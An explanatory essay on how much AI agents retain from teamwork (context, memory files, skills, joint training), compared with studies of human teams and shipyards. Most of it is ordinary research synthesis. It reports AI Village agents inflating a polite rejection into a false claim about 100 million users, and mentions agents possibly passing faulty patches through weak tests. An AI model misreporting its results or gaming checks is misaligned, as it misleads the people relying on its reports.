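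These results measure the fall in a scientist's output after a star's death, so a decline of 8.2% does not mean that the scientist kept 91.8% of what the star provided. A technique that the scientist learned from the star and kept contributes to output both before and after the death, so it cancels out in the formula above. The same method would give an effect of zero both for somebody who had learned everything from the partner and for somebody who had learned nothing. The decline includes any ability the survivor lost, as well as the loss of future joint work and new ideas from the star. The evidence on timing and on joint patents suggests that the lost work and ideas account for most of it.

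Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that American inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy. Inventors who had collaborated before were likely to move to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. This matches the pattern among analysts who moved with colleagues and has a similar weakness, because the inventors who stay together are probably the ones who worked best together. In a bankruptcy, inventors can also lose their laboratory and funding as well as their partners.

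### Shipyards that forget

The studies so far look at individuals who lost their teams. An employer also has to worry about the team that carries on after someone leaves. If the team's knowledge was in its members' heads, the team should get worse as they leave.

The best-known evidence comes from Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Yards needed less labour per ship as they built more of them. The usual learning curve explains this by the total number of ships a yard has ever built, which assumes that yards forget nothing. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed knowledge to fade:

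$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + q_t$$

Here $K_t$ is a yard's stock of production knowledge in month $t$, $q_t$ is its output that month, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. A yard that stops building still has 54% of its knowledge a year later if $\lambda$ is 0.95, but only 3% if $\lambda$ is 0.75.

Argote and colleagues concluded that knowledge decayed quickly, but they found that hiring and departures had no significant effect on productivity. Later researchers also had trouble linking a factory's loss of knowledge to the loss of its workers. One possible reason is that much of a shipyard's knowledge was in its layout, tools and routines, which stay when a welder leaves. Another is that the data were too crude to detect the effect of losing particular people.

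The decay may be smaller than it first appeared. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson rebuilt the data from original records in the National Archives and estimated much lower rates of forgetting. He had also questioned the learning in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997). At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose along with the amount of equipment per worker, while the quality of the ships fell, as measured by their chance of developing dangerous fractures. More equipment and less careful work can both raise output per worker even if nobody learns anything.

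Studies of AI teams could mistake other causes of improvement for learning. If a team of agents repairs more programs in its tenth week than in its first, the agents may have learned something, the operator may have given them better tools, or they may be submitting faulty patches that the tests are too weak to reject. If the tools caused the improvement, an agent that left the team without them would seem to have forgotten a skill it never had.

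### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

People inevitably learn from years in a team, so the field studies don't apply to AI agents that leave with unchanged weights and no saved files. The studies are more relevant to agents that keep notes or train together.

The losses that do not depend on human memory should carry over best to AI agents. The analyst who left Merrill no longer had its data or its assistants. If the patch-writer loses access to the agent that runs its tests, it will immediately do worse for the same reason. The loss of joint work should carry over too, as should the loss of a source of ideas, provided the partner had information or abilities the agent lacked.

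Agents that train together can also come to depend on familiar partners, sometimes more than people do. A surgeon remains competent at an unfamiliar hospital, but the two agents in *Stronger-MAS* were nearly useless after swapping roles.

Other findings depend on human motives or limits. Agents have no obvious reason to resent a newcomer's salary or to cling to old methods out of pride in past success. People also seem to build new partnerships slowly. Among the inventors in Jaravel and colleagues' control group, whose partners were still alive, new collaborators accounted for only about a quarter of later patents. An operator, by contrast, can replace a missing agent with an exact copy in moments if somebody kept its weights and files. The 15% drop in patents therefore can't be used to predict how much an agent would lose, or for how long.

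Agents' written procedures also do not fade from month to month, as a shipyard's knowledge might. The text remains, though it can become outdated when the software it describes changes, and agents may stop opening it.

Copying also lets an operator run the experiment that the researchers had to approximate with obituaries. The operator can copy the patch-writer just before the team breaks up, leave one copy in the team and test the other alone, then repeat this with as many copies as the budget allows. The copy that stays in the team serves as the control, so the operator doesn't have to find a stranger with a similar career. For another matched control, the operator can reset the patch-writer to its state before it joined the team and let it practise alone.

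Because AI teams are easy to copy, it is harder to know when one has broken up. The analysts who kept their performance after moving between banks had often persuaded colleagues to come with them and the new employer to hire the whole group. An AI team can move in the same way when someone copies its weights, files and rules of interaction to another machine, and the original team can keep running.

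## What AI agents carry in context, memory and written procedures

Most AI agents that work in teams have fixed weights, but they can still do much better during a job than before it because they read what the others have written. Whether an agent keeps that improvement depends on which texts and files it can still open after the team breaks up.

### Reading a peer's answer

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) scored every member of a team after each round of discussion, so we can follow a gain from beginning to end. In one experiment, ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from two different passages for each question. Each copy received one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant.

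Suppose ten agents are asked where the director of a certain film was born. One agent's passage names the director, another's gives that person's birthplace, and the other eight have unrelated passages. All ten first answer alone, and most can only guess. Each agent then picks a peer, and its next prompt contains its passage, the question, its own previous answer and the peer's previous answer. If the agent with the birthplace has picked the agent with the director's name, it can now combine the two facts. In the next round a third agent may read this answer and adopt it, but the only change to any agent is in its context.

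Before any discussion, the average agent answered 15.0% of 300 questions correctly. After five rounds of discussion, it answered 31.3% correctly. The team then moved to 300 new questions, and the agents' first answers were correct 15.4% of the time.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Choi and colleagues had four different models work on hard mathematics problems. Mistral-7B, the weakest, solved 4 of 131 problems alone and 80 after three rounds in a group that included the far stronger GPT-5. On the next 131 problems, its first answers were right 8 times.

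The gains disappeared because the prompt for a new question contained nothing from the discussion of the old ones. That follows from the design, so it is hardly a surprise. But the first answers on the second set amount to a solo test after a collaboration, and they show that the agents kept essentially nothing. (Mistral's 8 correct answers are no sign of learning, since the problems were different and its weights were the same.)

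Leaving the old discussions in the prompt might have helped Mistral, because a method that solves one mathematics problem often works on another. It would probably have helped the HotpotQA agents less, because knowing where one director was born doesn't help answer a question about a different film.

The agents did keep one gain, in how they picked peers. They used a small statistical model, separate from the language models, that learned from experience which peers were worth reading. Choi and colleagues froze this model after the first 300 questions. On the next 300, agents that used it reached 26.9% after five rounds, against 23.8% for agents that picked peers at random. This knowledge is about how to use a team, so it doesn't help an agent that has no peers.

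### Tools and shared files

Agents on longer jobs leave behind more than a few answers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models. Each had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new.

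This swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The swarm therefore found about ten vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three.

Much of the difference seems to come from where the agents searched. The independent agents had instructions to focus on each project's core directories, while the swarm could search wherever vulnerabilities seemed easiest to find, and about half of its finds were outside the core. Without those finds, the swarm's rate falls to roughly five per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in the core code. The rough figure still favours the swarm a little, especially since its 27 million tokens include those it spent outside the core. The independent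 agents could have been given the same freedom to search, and the overall gap might then have been much smaller.

The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so the swarm was at least doing something different. Its members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. A member could keep its tools if the operator saved its disk, but its specialism is easier to lose. All 45 agents started with the same model and prompt, so whatever made one of them a specialist must have been in its context or files.

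Anthropic doesn't report testing any agent alone after it had worked in the swarm, so we don't know whether a former member with its tools would find more vulnerabilities than a fresh agent with the same budget. There is some reason to doubt it would, because the swarm found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. If the tools had been making its members steadily better, that rate should have risen, unless the easy finds were also running out.

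A much larger team depended even more on shared files. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, had a lead agent and 999 helpers write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access and shared its work through a database and a Git repository, which tracks every version of its files.

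The database held instructions, tasks and notes. Agents used it to claim tasks so that others would not duplicate them, to pass on what they had learned, and to log what they had finished. The repository held the Lean files and the team's plans. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

Martin and colleagues also gave the new team 47 lemmas (intermediate results) from an earlier project, in which dozens of agents directed by a researcher had formalised the theorem in September 2026. Lemmas are close to ideal for passing on, because Lean can confirm that they are true and an agent can use them without knowing how anyone proved them. The new team used a third as many output tokens as the first. But it also had a newer model and different coordination tools, so we can't tell from this comparison how many tokens the lemmas saved.

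The September project shows how much a team can depend on its records. The agents failed in early attempts because they lost track of the state of the work, and succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of which statements still needed proof. A helper that left with only its own notes would have a small part of that information.

A helper that left with the whole repository would have the finished proof, but it would not necessarily be better at mathematics. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar case, in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, and any agent with the code can now compile C programs. Testing whether that agent has also become better at writing compilers would require asking it to write a different one.

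### Memory files that agents write for themselves

Unlike a shared database, which belongs to the team, a memory file usually belongs to one agent, so it is the most natural thing for an agent to take when it leaves the team.

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents shared goals such as raising money for charity and lets the public watch. It now has 27 agents that run eight hours a day. Kozobarich explains how their memory works in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. At the start of a session, an agent's prompt contains its identity, its tools, the current goal, recent chat messages and its memory file. The agent takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it has to decide what to add to the file. When the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. The next session starts with the updated file.

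An agent can lose information each time it summarizes its context. Sometimes it forgets that it has done a job and does it again. Kozobarich thinks it is harder to notice when an agent keeps a conclusion but loses the doubts about it. For example, an agent may write that it has verified something, and after a few more summaries have no record of how it did so or how well.

In one case, the agents built a web tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated this as evidence that the tool was useful and saved it to memory as something to mention in future messages. The claim became more exaggerated, and by the end they were telling people that Heifer's staff were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

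Any agent that left the Village with that memory file would have taken the false claim with it. Its former colleagues could no longer have questioned the claim, although in this case they had helped to inflate it.

Good records can also fail to help because nobody opens them. Village agents write onboarding guides but do not point newcomers to them, and they write up lessons that they later rediscover. Kozobarich describes a similar result from TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents could leave documents for their successors. The documents made a difference only when later agents read and reworked them.

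These observations come from a long-running project, and Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. They show how a memory file can go wrong, but not how often an agent does better with one than without.

### One agent in place of a team

If an agent could write down everything its team did, it might be able to do the whole job itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a brief, general argument that this must be possible in principle. Each agent is a program, and fixed rules determine how the agents exchange messages, so one larger program can contain all of them. It runs the first agent until it produces a message, passes the message to the second, runs that one, and continues until it has the team's final answer. The overhead is at most polynomial, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power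 of the original.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a member keeps anything it gained from the team. The larger program is still the whole team, because it contains every member as well as the rules. If one member is a model that is good at mathematics and another is a model that is good at coding, the program needs both sets of weights.

Polynomial overhead can also mean a very long wait. If all 1,000 agents on the Fermat project were busy for the full 28.7 hours, a single agent working at the same speed would need 28,700 hours, or more than three years, to do the same work.

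The argument is more useful to a departing member when the whole team runs on one model, because that member then needs only one copy of the weights. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one agent playing each role in turn can then produce the same distribution of transcripts as the team. The proof assumes that tools always give the same result for the same input, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible record, and that the lone agent picks words by the same method as the team. At the first step, the team and the lone agent give the same model the same instructions and text, so the first message has the same distribution. The record they take into the second step then has the same distribution too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

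In practice, a single agent closely matched the teams, with one clear exception. In the experiments, the agent ran the same workflows as teams that AFlow, an automatic design method, had built from GPT-4o mini. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Agent with no workflow | One agent playing every role | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.0 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
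| MATH (harder mathematics) | 51.3 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| DROP (reading) | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| HotpotQA (two-passage questions) | 71.1 | 68.4 | 72.1 |

On DROP, the lone agent kept 14.9 points of the team's 16.9-point advantage, or 88%. But asking the model to reason step by step was enough alone to raise its score to 78.9. Relative to that score, the lone agent kept about half of the team's gain.

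On HotpotQA, it did worse than an agent with no workflow. The proof assumes that the lone agent sees exactly what a team member would have seen at each step. In the experiment, the instructions and output of every role piled up in one conversation, and the extra text may have hurt its performance. The extra text can't fully explain the result, because a second set of workflows, which the researchers designed for a single agent, scored 73.5 on the same test whether a team or one agent ran them.

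The lone agent also needed the role instructions and the code that determines whose turn it is. Without these, its results return to those in the first column of the table.

### Team procedures rewritten as skills

A skill file can hold a simplified version of how a team works. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned the roles in a team into instructions that one agent follows in a single reply. For example, a team with one agent to break a problem down, one to solve it and one to check the solution became a prompt with a skill for each step. The single agent scored 92% on GSM8K, compared with the team's 94%, and 88% on HotpotQA, compared with the team's 84%. It used 54% fewer tokens on average, mostly because agents no longer had to send each other the same material.

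These results are weaker evidence of retention than they seem, because Li did not report the agent's score without the skills. The model was again GPT-4o mini, which scored 87% on GSM8K with a plain prompt in the experiments above, so the team had little advantage for the agent to keep. On a programming test, the team and the agent both scored 100%, but the test checked only that the code was syntactically valid.

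Li argues that the conversion works only if the members can take turns without losing information, share one record of the work and run on the same model. These conditions rule out debates between opponents, agents with private information, and teams that make several independent attempts and pick the best.

The difficulty with the last of these comes from putting everything in one context, even though one program can simulate any team. An agent that writes a second attempt with the first still in view is not making an independent attempt. The operator can open a fresh context for each attempt, but then the job no longer fits into a single reply.

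When the members of a team each hold private information, a single agent that has all of it may do better than the team it replaces. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew something the others did not. With most models, the groups chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, though groups running on the newer Mythos 5 managed about 85%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The team's knowledge was more useful when one agent held all of it, but somebody has to gather it for that agent before the team separates.

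An agent that has worked in many teams also faces the problem of finding the right skill. Li tested this with artificial libraries of different sizes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked the correct skill more than 90% of the time from a library of 20, but only about 20% of the time from a library of 200. Similar descriptions caused many of the mistakes. With 20 clearly different skills the models made no mistakes, but replacing half of them with near-duplicates of the rest cut accuracy by 18–30%. Sorting a large library into categories helped. Newer models can probably handle more skills, but an agent that worked in a series of similar teams would collect near-duplicates.

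### The same agent with and without a team's procedure

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, ran the comparison that Li's experiment lacks. They took published workflows for data analysis, several of which divide the work among specialised modules or agents, and converted each into a skill. They tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without these skills. They also tested it with a skill that another method, EvoSkill, had developed by analysing failed attempts. The EvoSkill skill serves as a rough matched control.

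| Task | No skill | Skill from failed attempts | Skill from the workflow | Original workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a statistical method (textbook problems) | 61.5 | 71.8 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 59.2 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 60.0 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| Finding causal links (DWDClimate) | 55.8 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| Finding causal links (Child) | 80.3 | 90.0 | 95.2 | 65.3 |
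| Finding causal links (AutoMPG) | 67.0 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 73.7 |

On the BIRD queries, the agent with the workflow's skill gained 8.2 points of a possible 10.2, a retention share of 80%. But with a skill from failed attempts it gained 6.8 points, so only 1.4 points seem to be due to the workflow. The textbook problems had the best result, with a share of 129%, and the agent scored 17.9 points higher with the workflow's skill than with the one from failed attempts. On AutoMPG, the workflow's skill made the agent slightly worse, for a share of −27%. On Child, the share is meaningless because the workflow did worse than an agent with no skill, though the workflow's skill raised the agent's score by 15 points.

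These skills describe a way of organising work that researchers designed, and contain nothing that agents discovered while collaborating. The experiment therefore shows that one agent can achieve much of a workflow's performance by using a written procedure, but it doesn't show whether agents would write such good procedures themselves.

The effect of a skill also depends on how you score the task. An earlier version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, from April 2026, reported anything from a 28% improvement to a 2% loss on the same task, depending on the measure. The August revision explains this with the example of estimating cause and effect, such as how much a training scheme raised people's wages. One measure is whether the agent chose the right statistical method, and another is how close its estimate came to the true number.

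Xu and colleagues kept a skill's tools and factual knowledge the same and added its guidance, the instructions about what to do and in what order. On the textbook problems, this improved the choice of method by 19.6 points but worsened the numerical estimates by 10.3 (on a scale adjusted for how much room there was to improve).

They attribute this to guidance narrowing what an agent tries. Narrowing helps when only one method counts as correct and the guidance leads to it. But when several methods may get close to the right number, guidance that prescribes one can exclude a better estimate.

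They measure this before writing any skill, by running the agent several times on the same question and comparing every pair of runs:

$$F = 1 - \rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation between how differently two runs behaved and how differently they scored. When F is near 0, runs that behave differently also score differently, so it matters which path the agent takes. When F is near 1, there is no such pattern. F was 0.10 for choosing the method and 1.03 for the numerical estimate. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of adding guidance fell as F rose, with a correlation of −0.80.

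The figure of 0.10 is partly an artifact of the measurement, because Xu and colleagues described each run by the method it chose, and the score depends on that same choice. When they compared records of the runs with the chosen method removed, they got 0.55 and 1.12, a smaller gap in the same direction.

If this holds for other kinds of work, the patch-writer should be selective about what it takes from its team. A script that reproduces crashes is likely to stay useful. The rule to keep every change small may have helped the team, but it will hinder the patch-writer when a program needs a large change.

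## Training experiments: agents trained together and tested apart

A skill file helps an agent only while the agent can open it, whereas what an agent learns through training stays in its weights. Joint training therefore seems to give an agent the best chance of keeping what its team could do. An agent may still learn skills that work only inside the team, and testing it without its partners shows whether it has. Two of the experiments below report scores from such tests.

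### How a team's reward changes an agent's weights

These experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose the three agents that repair programs work on the same faulty program eight times, and their final patch passes the tests in two of the eight runs. A successful run earns a reward of 1 and a failed run earns 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each run's reward into an advantage:

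$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for run $i$. The two successes each have an advantage of about 1.7, and the six failures each have about −0.6. Some versions skip the division. Training adjusts the weights so that everything the agents wrote in the successful runs becomes slightly more likely, and everything they wrote in the failed runs becomes slightly less likely. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the agents learn nothing from that program.

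The whole team usually gets the same reward, which makes it hard to reward each agent for its own contribution. If the log-reader misdiagnoses the fault and the patch-writer fixes it anyway, training makes the log-reader more likely to repeat the mistake. Wrong answers were often rewarded in the team of three voters and an aggregator that Zeng and colleagues trained on mathematics problems. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters (weights), 19% of the voters' wrong answers came in runs that earned the reward.

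Researchers can add a reward for each agent's own work to the team's reward, as in *Stronger-MAS*. There, a coder gets this extra reward for the tests its program passes, and a tester gets it when a program known to be correct passes the tester's tests.

### One set of weights or several

The roles in a team can share one set of weights, with a different prompt for each role, or each role can have its own weights. This choice greatly affects what an agent keeps when it leaves the team. If the roles share weights, the patch-writer keeps what training taught every role, because there is only one model, whereas a patch-writer with its own weights keeps only what it learned in its own role.

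Teams do better with separate weights on some tasks and with shared weights on others. In *Stronger-MAS*, a small model scored 24.0% on the programming test LiveCodeBench with separate weights for coder and tester, and 20.9% with shared weights. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, shared weights did better, at 39.6% against 35.2%. The two mathematics roles overlap, so training on one probably helps with the other, whereas writing code and writing tests are quite different jobs.

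Shared weights can also learn slowly when the agents' outputs differ in length. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the training method averaged over the length of each output, which gave the aggregator's short verdicts disproportionate influence on the shared weights, so the voters, whose answers were much longer, improved slowly. After the researchers corrected for length, the shared model made 90% of its expected gain by training step 136 instead of step 281. Models with separate weights took about 109 steps.

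### A leader that learned from three peers

Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train a Leader*, came close to the ideal experiment by training a model with a team and then testing it both with and without that team. The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, led three peers, which were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The peers first answered a question independently. The leader read their answers, reasoned about them and wrote its own, which the peers then used to revise theirs. This continued for five rounds.

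Training changed only the leader's weights, so the peers could not have learned anything lasting. The leader was first trained with supervision to imitate solutions that start with a mistake and then correct it. It then practised on questions with one answer from each peer in its prompt, and earned a reward when its final answer was correct. To choose these questions, the researchers collected four answers from each peer to every training question and dropped the questions that the peers found easy.

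The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Big-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), MATH and MMLU. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Leader | Big-Bench Hard | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tested alone | 73.3 | 66.6 | 73.4 |
| Trained alone, tested alone | 79.1 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Trained with peers, tested alone | 85.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Trained with peers, tested with them | 88.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
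| Retention share | 82% | 66% | 48% |
| Part of the share beyond training alone | 43% | 18% | 31% |

On Big-Bench Hard, the leader kept 12.2 points of a 14.9-point advantage. Training without peers would have given it 5.8 of those points, so the other 6.4 seem to come from the peers.

Estornell and colleagues suggest that reading other models' answers during training helps the leader even when it later works without them, because those answers broaden what it tries. A model practising alone learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, because every advantage is zero. If a peer's answer contains the right idea, the leader will sometimes succeed, and training can then strengthen the reasoning that produced the correct answer. Some of that reasoning apparently still works when the peer's answer is missing.

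The share was lowest on MMLU, perhaps because the test depends so much on facts. A peer that knows the answer to an anatomy question can help the leader with it, but that answer doesn't help the leader with a later question about contract law.

The leader also learned from models that were mostly weaker than itself. Before training, it scored 73.3 on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 65.9 for Gemma and 63.8 for Llama. In the experiments where people estimated distances, the best member of a group gained nothing from discussion. The leader probably did gain because its training checked every answer against the correct one, whereas people in a discussion usually have no answer key. A good idea from a weaker peer is useful if the leader is reliably rewarded for picking it out.

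Variety among the peers also seems to matter. A leader trained and tested with three copies of Qwen scored 81.6 on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 88.2 for the mixed team. On MATH, the team with the copies scored slightly higher, at 76.7 against 76.2. Gemma and Llama each scored about 47 on MATH, nearly 20 points below Qwen, so they may have contributed little there.

These shares may understate how much the leader kept. The team wrote 20 replies (four models over five rounds) while the leader alone wrote one, and part of the difference between the last two sets of scores may come from that extra computation.

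Most of the team's advantage also came from the training. With an untrained leader, the same team scored 76.4 on Big-Bench Hard, only 3.1 points above the leader alone, and on MMLU it scored slightly below the leader alone. After training, the leader alone beat that original team on all three tests. The retention share compares the trained leader with the trained team, a much higher standard.

### Whether the leader's control was a fair match

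The leader trained alone, meant as a matched control, may have had less training. Estornell and colleagues say at one point that it had both a supervised stage and reinforcement learning, but they mention only reinforcement learning in their detailed description of its training.

Adding the supervised stage raised the leader's score with its team by 1.7 points on Big-Bench Hard, 1.2 on MATH and 2.3 on MMLU. The leader tested alone beat the control by 6.4, 1.7 and 1.5 points on the same benchmarks. If the control missed the supervised stage and would have gained as much from it as the team did, the leader would be ahead by only 4.7 points on Big-Bench Hard and 0.5 on MATH, and behind by 0.8 on MMLU. Only the lead on Big-Bench Hard would then be convincing. This estimate is rough, since the stage might help a model more or less when it works alone.

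In another control, the researchers trained a model without peers to revise its own earlier answers. After five rounds of revision, it scored 85.7 on Big-Bench Hard, 72.0 on MATH and 76.2 on MMLU, nearly the same as the team-trained leader working alone. This doesn't show that the two models were equally capable, because the self-revising model had five rounds and the leader had one reply. But the leader may have gained partly from practice at improving drafts, which a model can get from its own drafts.

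The retention shares also come from a single model. With Gemma or Llama as the leader, the trained team again did better than the same model trained alone, but Estornell and colleagues do not report scores for those leaders working without the team.

### Voters that learned less than they would have alone

Each voter in a voting team answers before it sees anything from the others, so its answer also tests how well it works alone. Because Zeng and colleagues graded every voter's answer, we can calculate retention shares for voting teams too. The table gives results on mathematics problems, with separate weights for the voters and the aggregator, at the point in training where the team did best.

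| Parameters | Voter before | Voter after | Trained team | Same model trained alone | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10% | 21% | 29% | 29% | 58% |
| 1.7 billion | 27% | 43% | 51% | 45% | 67% |
| 4 billion | 47% | 58% | 66% | 60% | 58% |

In the middle row, the voter kept about two thirds of the team's advantage, much like the leader on MATH, but scored slightly below the 45% that the same model would have reached after a similar amount of training alone. At the smallest size, the voter was about 8 points worse than if it had trained alone.

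The shared reward can't fully explain why the voters fell behind the model trained alone. It could contribute, because it reinforces a voter's wrong answers whenever the other voters are right. But when Zeng and colleagues scored each voter on its own answer instead, the voters still fell behind later in training.

They also tested whether a model trained alone could do the team's work, by putting it in every role of the untrained team and comparing the result with joint training. The model trained alone did as well or better on both mathematics and programming, in the voting team and in a team where an orchestrator writes a plan for three workers and a synthesizer combines their answers. With 4-billion-parameter models, the orchestrator team solved 67.9% of the mathematics problems when trained jointly with separate weights, and 76.1% with the solo-trained model in every role. An operator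 who wants agents that are useful both in such a team and outside it might do best to train them alone.

Zeng and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance. They also used small models and problems that can be solved in a single reply. Joint training might help more on long projects that involve tools.

### A partner that a simple rule could replace

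The team that did beat solo training paired the generator that leaves many answers unfinished with the evaluator that sends them back, each with its own weights. In mathematics, this pair beat the solo-trained model in the same roles at all three sizes. In programming, it did so only at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the pair scored 30.3% and the solo-trained model scored 39.3%.

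In mathematics, the largest generator's first attempts were right 47% of the time before training and 40% afterwards, while the pair rose from 48% to 75%. That gives a retention share of −25%, but the generator may not have lost ability, because 60% of those first attempts ran into the length limit. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of what the generator can do by itself.

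A better test is to remove the evaluator but still let the generator continue whenever it reaches its length limit. Zeng and colleagues did this with a fixed rule that sends a standard message asking the generator to go on. With the two larger models, the rule worked about as well as the trained evaluator. By the end of training, then, these generators could keep nearly all of the pair's advantage without the evaluator, as long as the operator supplied a few lines of code to tell them to continue.

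The pair's lead over solo training also depends on the length limit for each answer, which was 5,120 tokens. When the solo-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model could write one answer twice that long, it scored 57.4%, against the pair's 57.6%. With three times the limit, the solo-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 76.3%, against the pair's 75.2%. Only the smallest pair kept a clear lead, scoring 39.5% against 34.6% for the solo-trained model with three times the limit.

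### When the team hides a member's decline

Too much team training can leave an agent worse on its own than it was before training. In the 4-billion-parameter orchestrator team with separate weights, the workers' own answers to mathematics problems were right 45% of the time before training, 56% after 100 steps and 34% after 180. The team's accuracy rose from 54% to 68%, then fell to 61%, which was still higher than before training.

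The workers still had a plan from the orchestrator, so this is not quite a solo test. They had also begun to write too much, and by step 180 the length limit cut off 62% of their answers. The synthesizer could often complete the job, but a worker on its own would not have had that help, though a longer limit might have helped.

Teamwork does not seem to have caused the decline. Zeng and colleagues found a similar decline in a model they trained alone with the same number of weight updates as the voters in their voting team. When they combined the voters' updates, the decline did not appear during the run. Teamwork did make the problem harder to see, because the orchestrator team's score fell by 7 points while the workers' accuracy fell by 22.

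### What a role swap measures

The two agents in *Stronger-MAS* whose accuracy collapsed after a swap had trained on Plan-Path, a task that involves finding a route across a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. One agent writes a program to compute the route. The other checks the program and its output against the map and gives the final list of moves. Both agents start from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model but have separate weights.

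| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 5% |
| Two agents trained separately, each tested alone | 11% and 14.5% |
| The same two agents, put together | 16% |
| Two agents trained together | 96% |
| The jointly trained agents with roles swapped | 6% |

After the swap, the agent that had learned to write programs must check them, and the agent that had learned to check them must write them. Neither uses the skill it learned, and each depends on a partner with the same problem. Their poor performance therefore does not show how much of its skill either agent would keep if it left the pair and did its original job elsewhere.

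*Stronger-MAS* does not report a solo test of either jointly trained agent. In such a test, the program-writer would run its program and submit the route directly. It might do well, because the transcripts show it learning to write standard search algorithms, and a correct search algorithm will find a route whenever one exists. The checker would probably do worse without a program to check. The retention share could therefore be high for one agent and low for the other.

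Sokoban, a related puzzle in which the player must push boxes onto targets, shows how narrow the checker's skill can be. One agent computes a path for the box. Before training, its partner followed that path itself and walked into a wall. Training taught the partner to walk round behind the box first and then push. The partner gained a real skill, but it applies that skill to a path the other agent has computed.

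It is unclear how much of the pair's advantage over a single agent comes from tools, because the pair could run code while the single agent had to choose its moves directly. With a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, an untrained single agent solved 12% of the Plan-Path problems and an untrained pair solved 71%. Training raised the pair to 96%. So 59 of the 84 points between the untrained single agent and the trained pair came before any joint training, and a single agent that could run code might have gained many of those 59.

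Access to code was not enough for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The untrained pair solved only 10%, and agents trained separately solved 16% when paired. Joint training clearly helped this pair, but there is no comparison with a lone agent trained with a code runner, which might also have learned to write the search program.

The collapse also depends on giving the agents separate weights. When both roles in *Stronger-MAS* shared one set of weights, the small model again reached 96% on Plan-Path. Swapping the roles would change nothing, since the same model plays both. That model could also work without a partner by playing each role in turn, if the operator kept the prompts and the code runner.

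### Learning to suit one partner

Agents were learning to suit only their training partners before language models existed. Two agents that learn a cooperative card game by playing only with each other can settle on private signals, such as a certain discard that means "play your newest card". They may score very well together and badly with anyone else, because they have learned how one particular partner plays as well as how to play the game.

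*MAPoRL* (2025), a method for training language models to collaborate, includes a small mathematical model of how this can happen. Two agents interact for two turns, and the partner collaborates with a fixed probability $\pi$. The other agent does best to collaborate when

$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

Here $R_{\text{ind}}$ is the reward for working independently, $R_{\text{syn}}$ is the reward when collaboration produces a benefit, and $R_{\text{col}}$ is the reward for collaborating without that benefit. If these are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the agent should collaborate only if its partner does so at least a quarter of the time. An agent trained with a partner that collaborates one time in ten will learn to work independently, and it may continue to do so with a partner that collaborates much more often. According to *MAPoRL*'s analysis, two agents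 that both learn under these rewards will end up collaborating.

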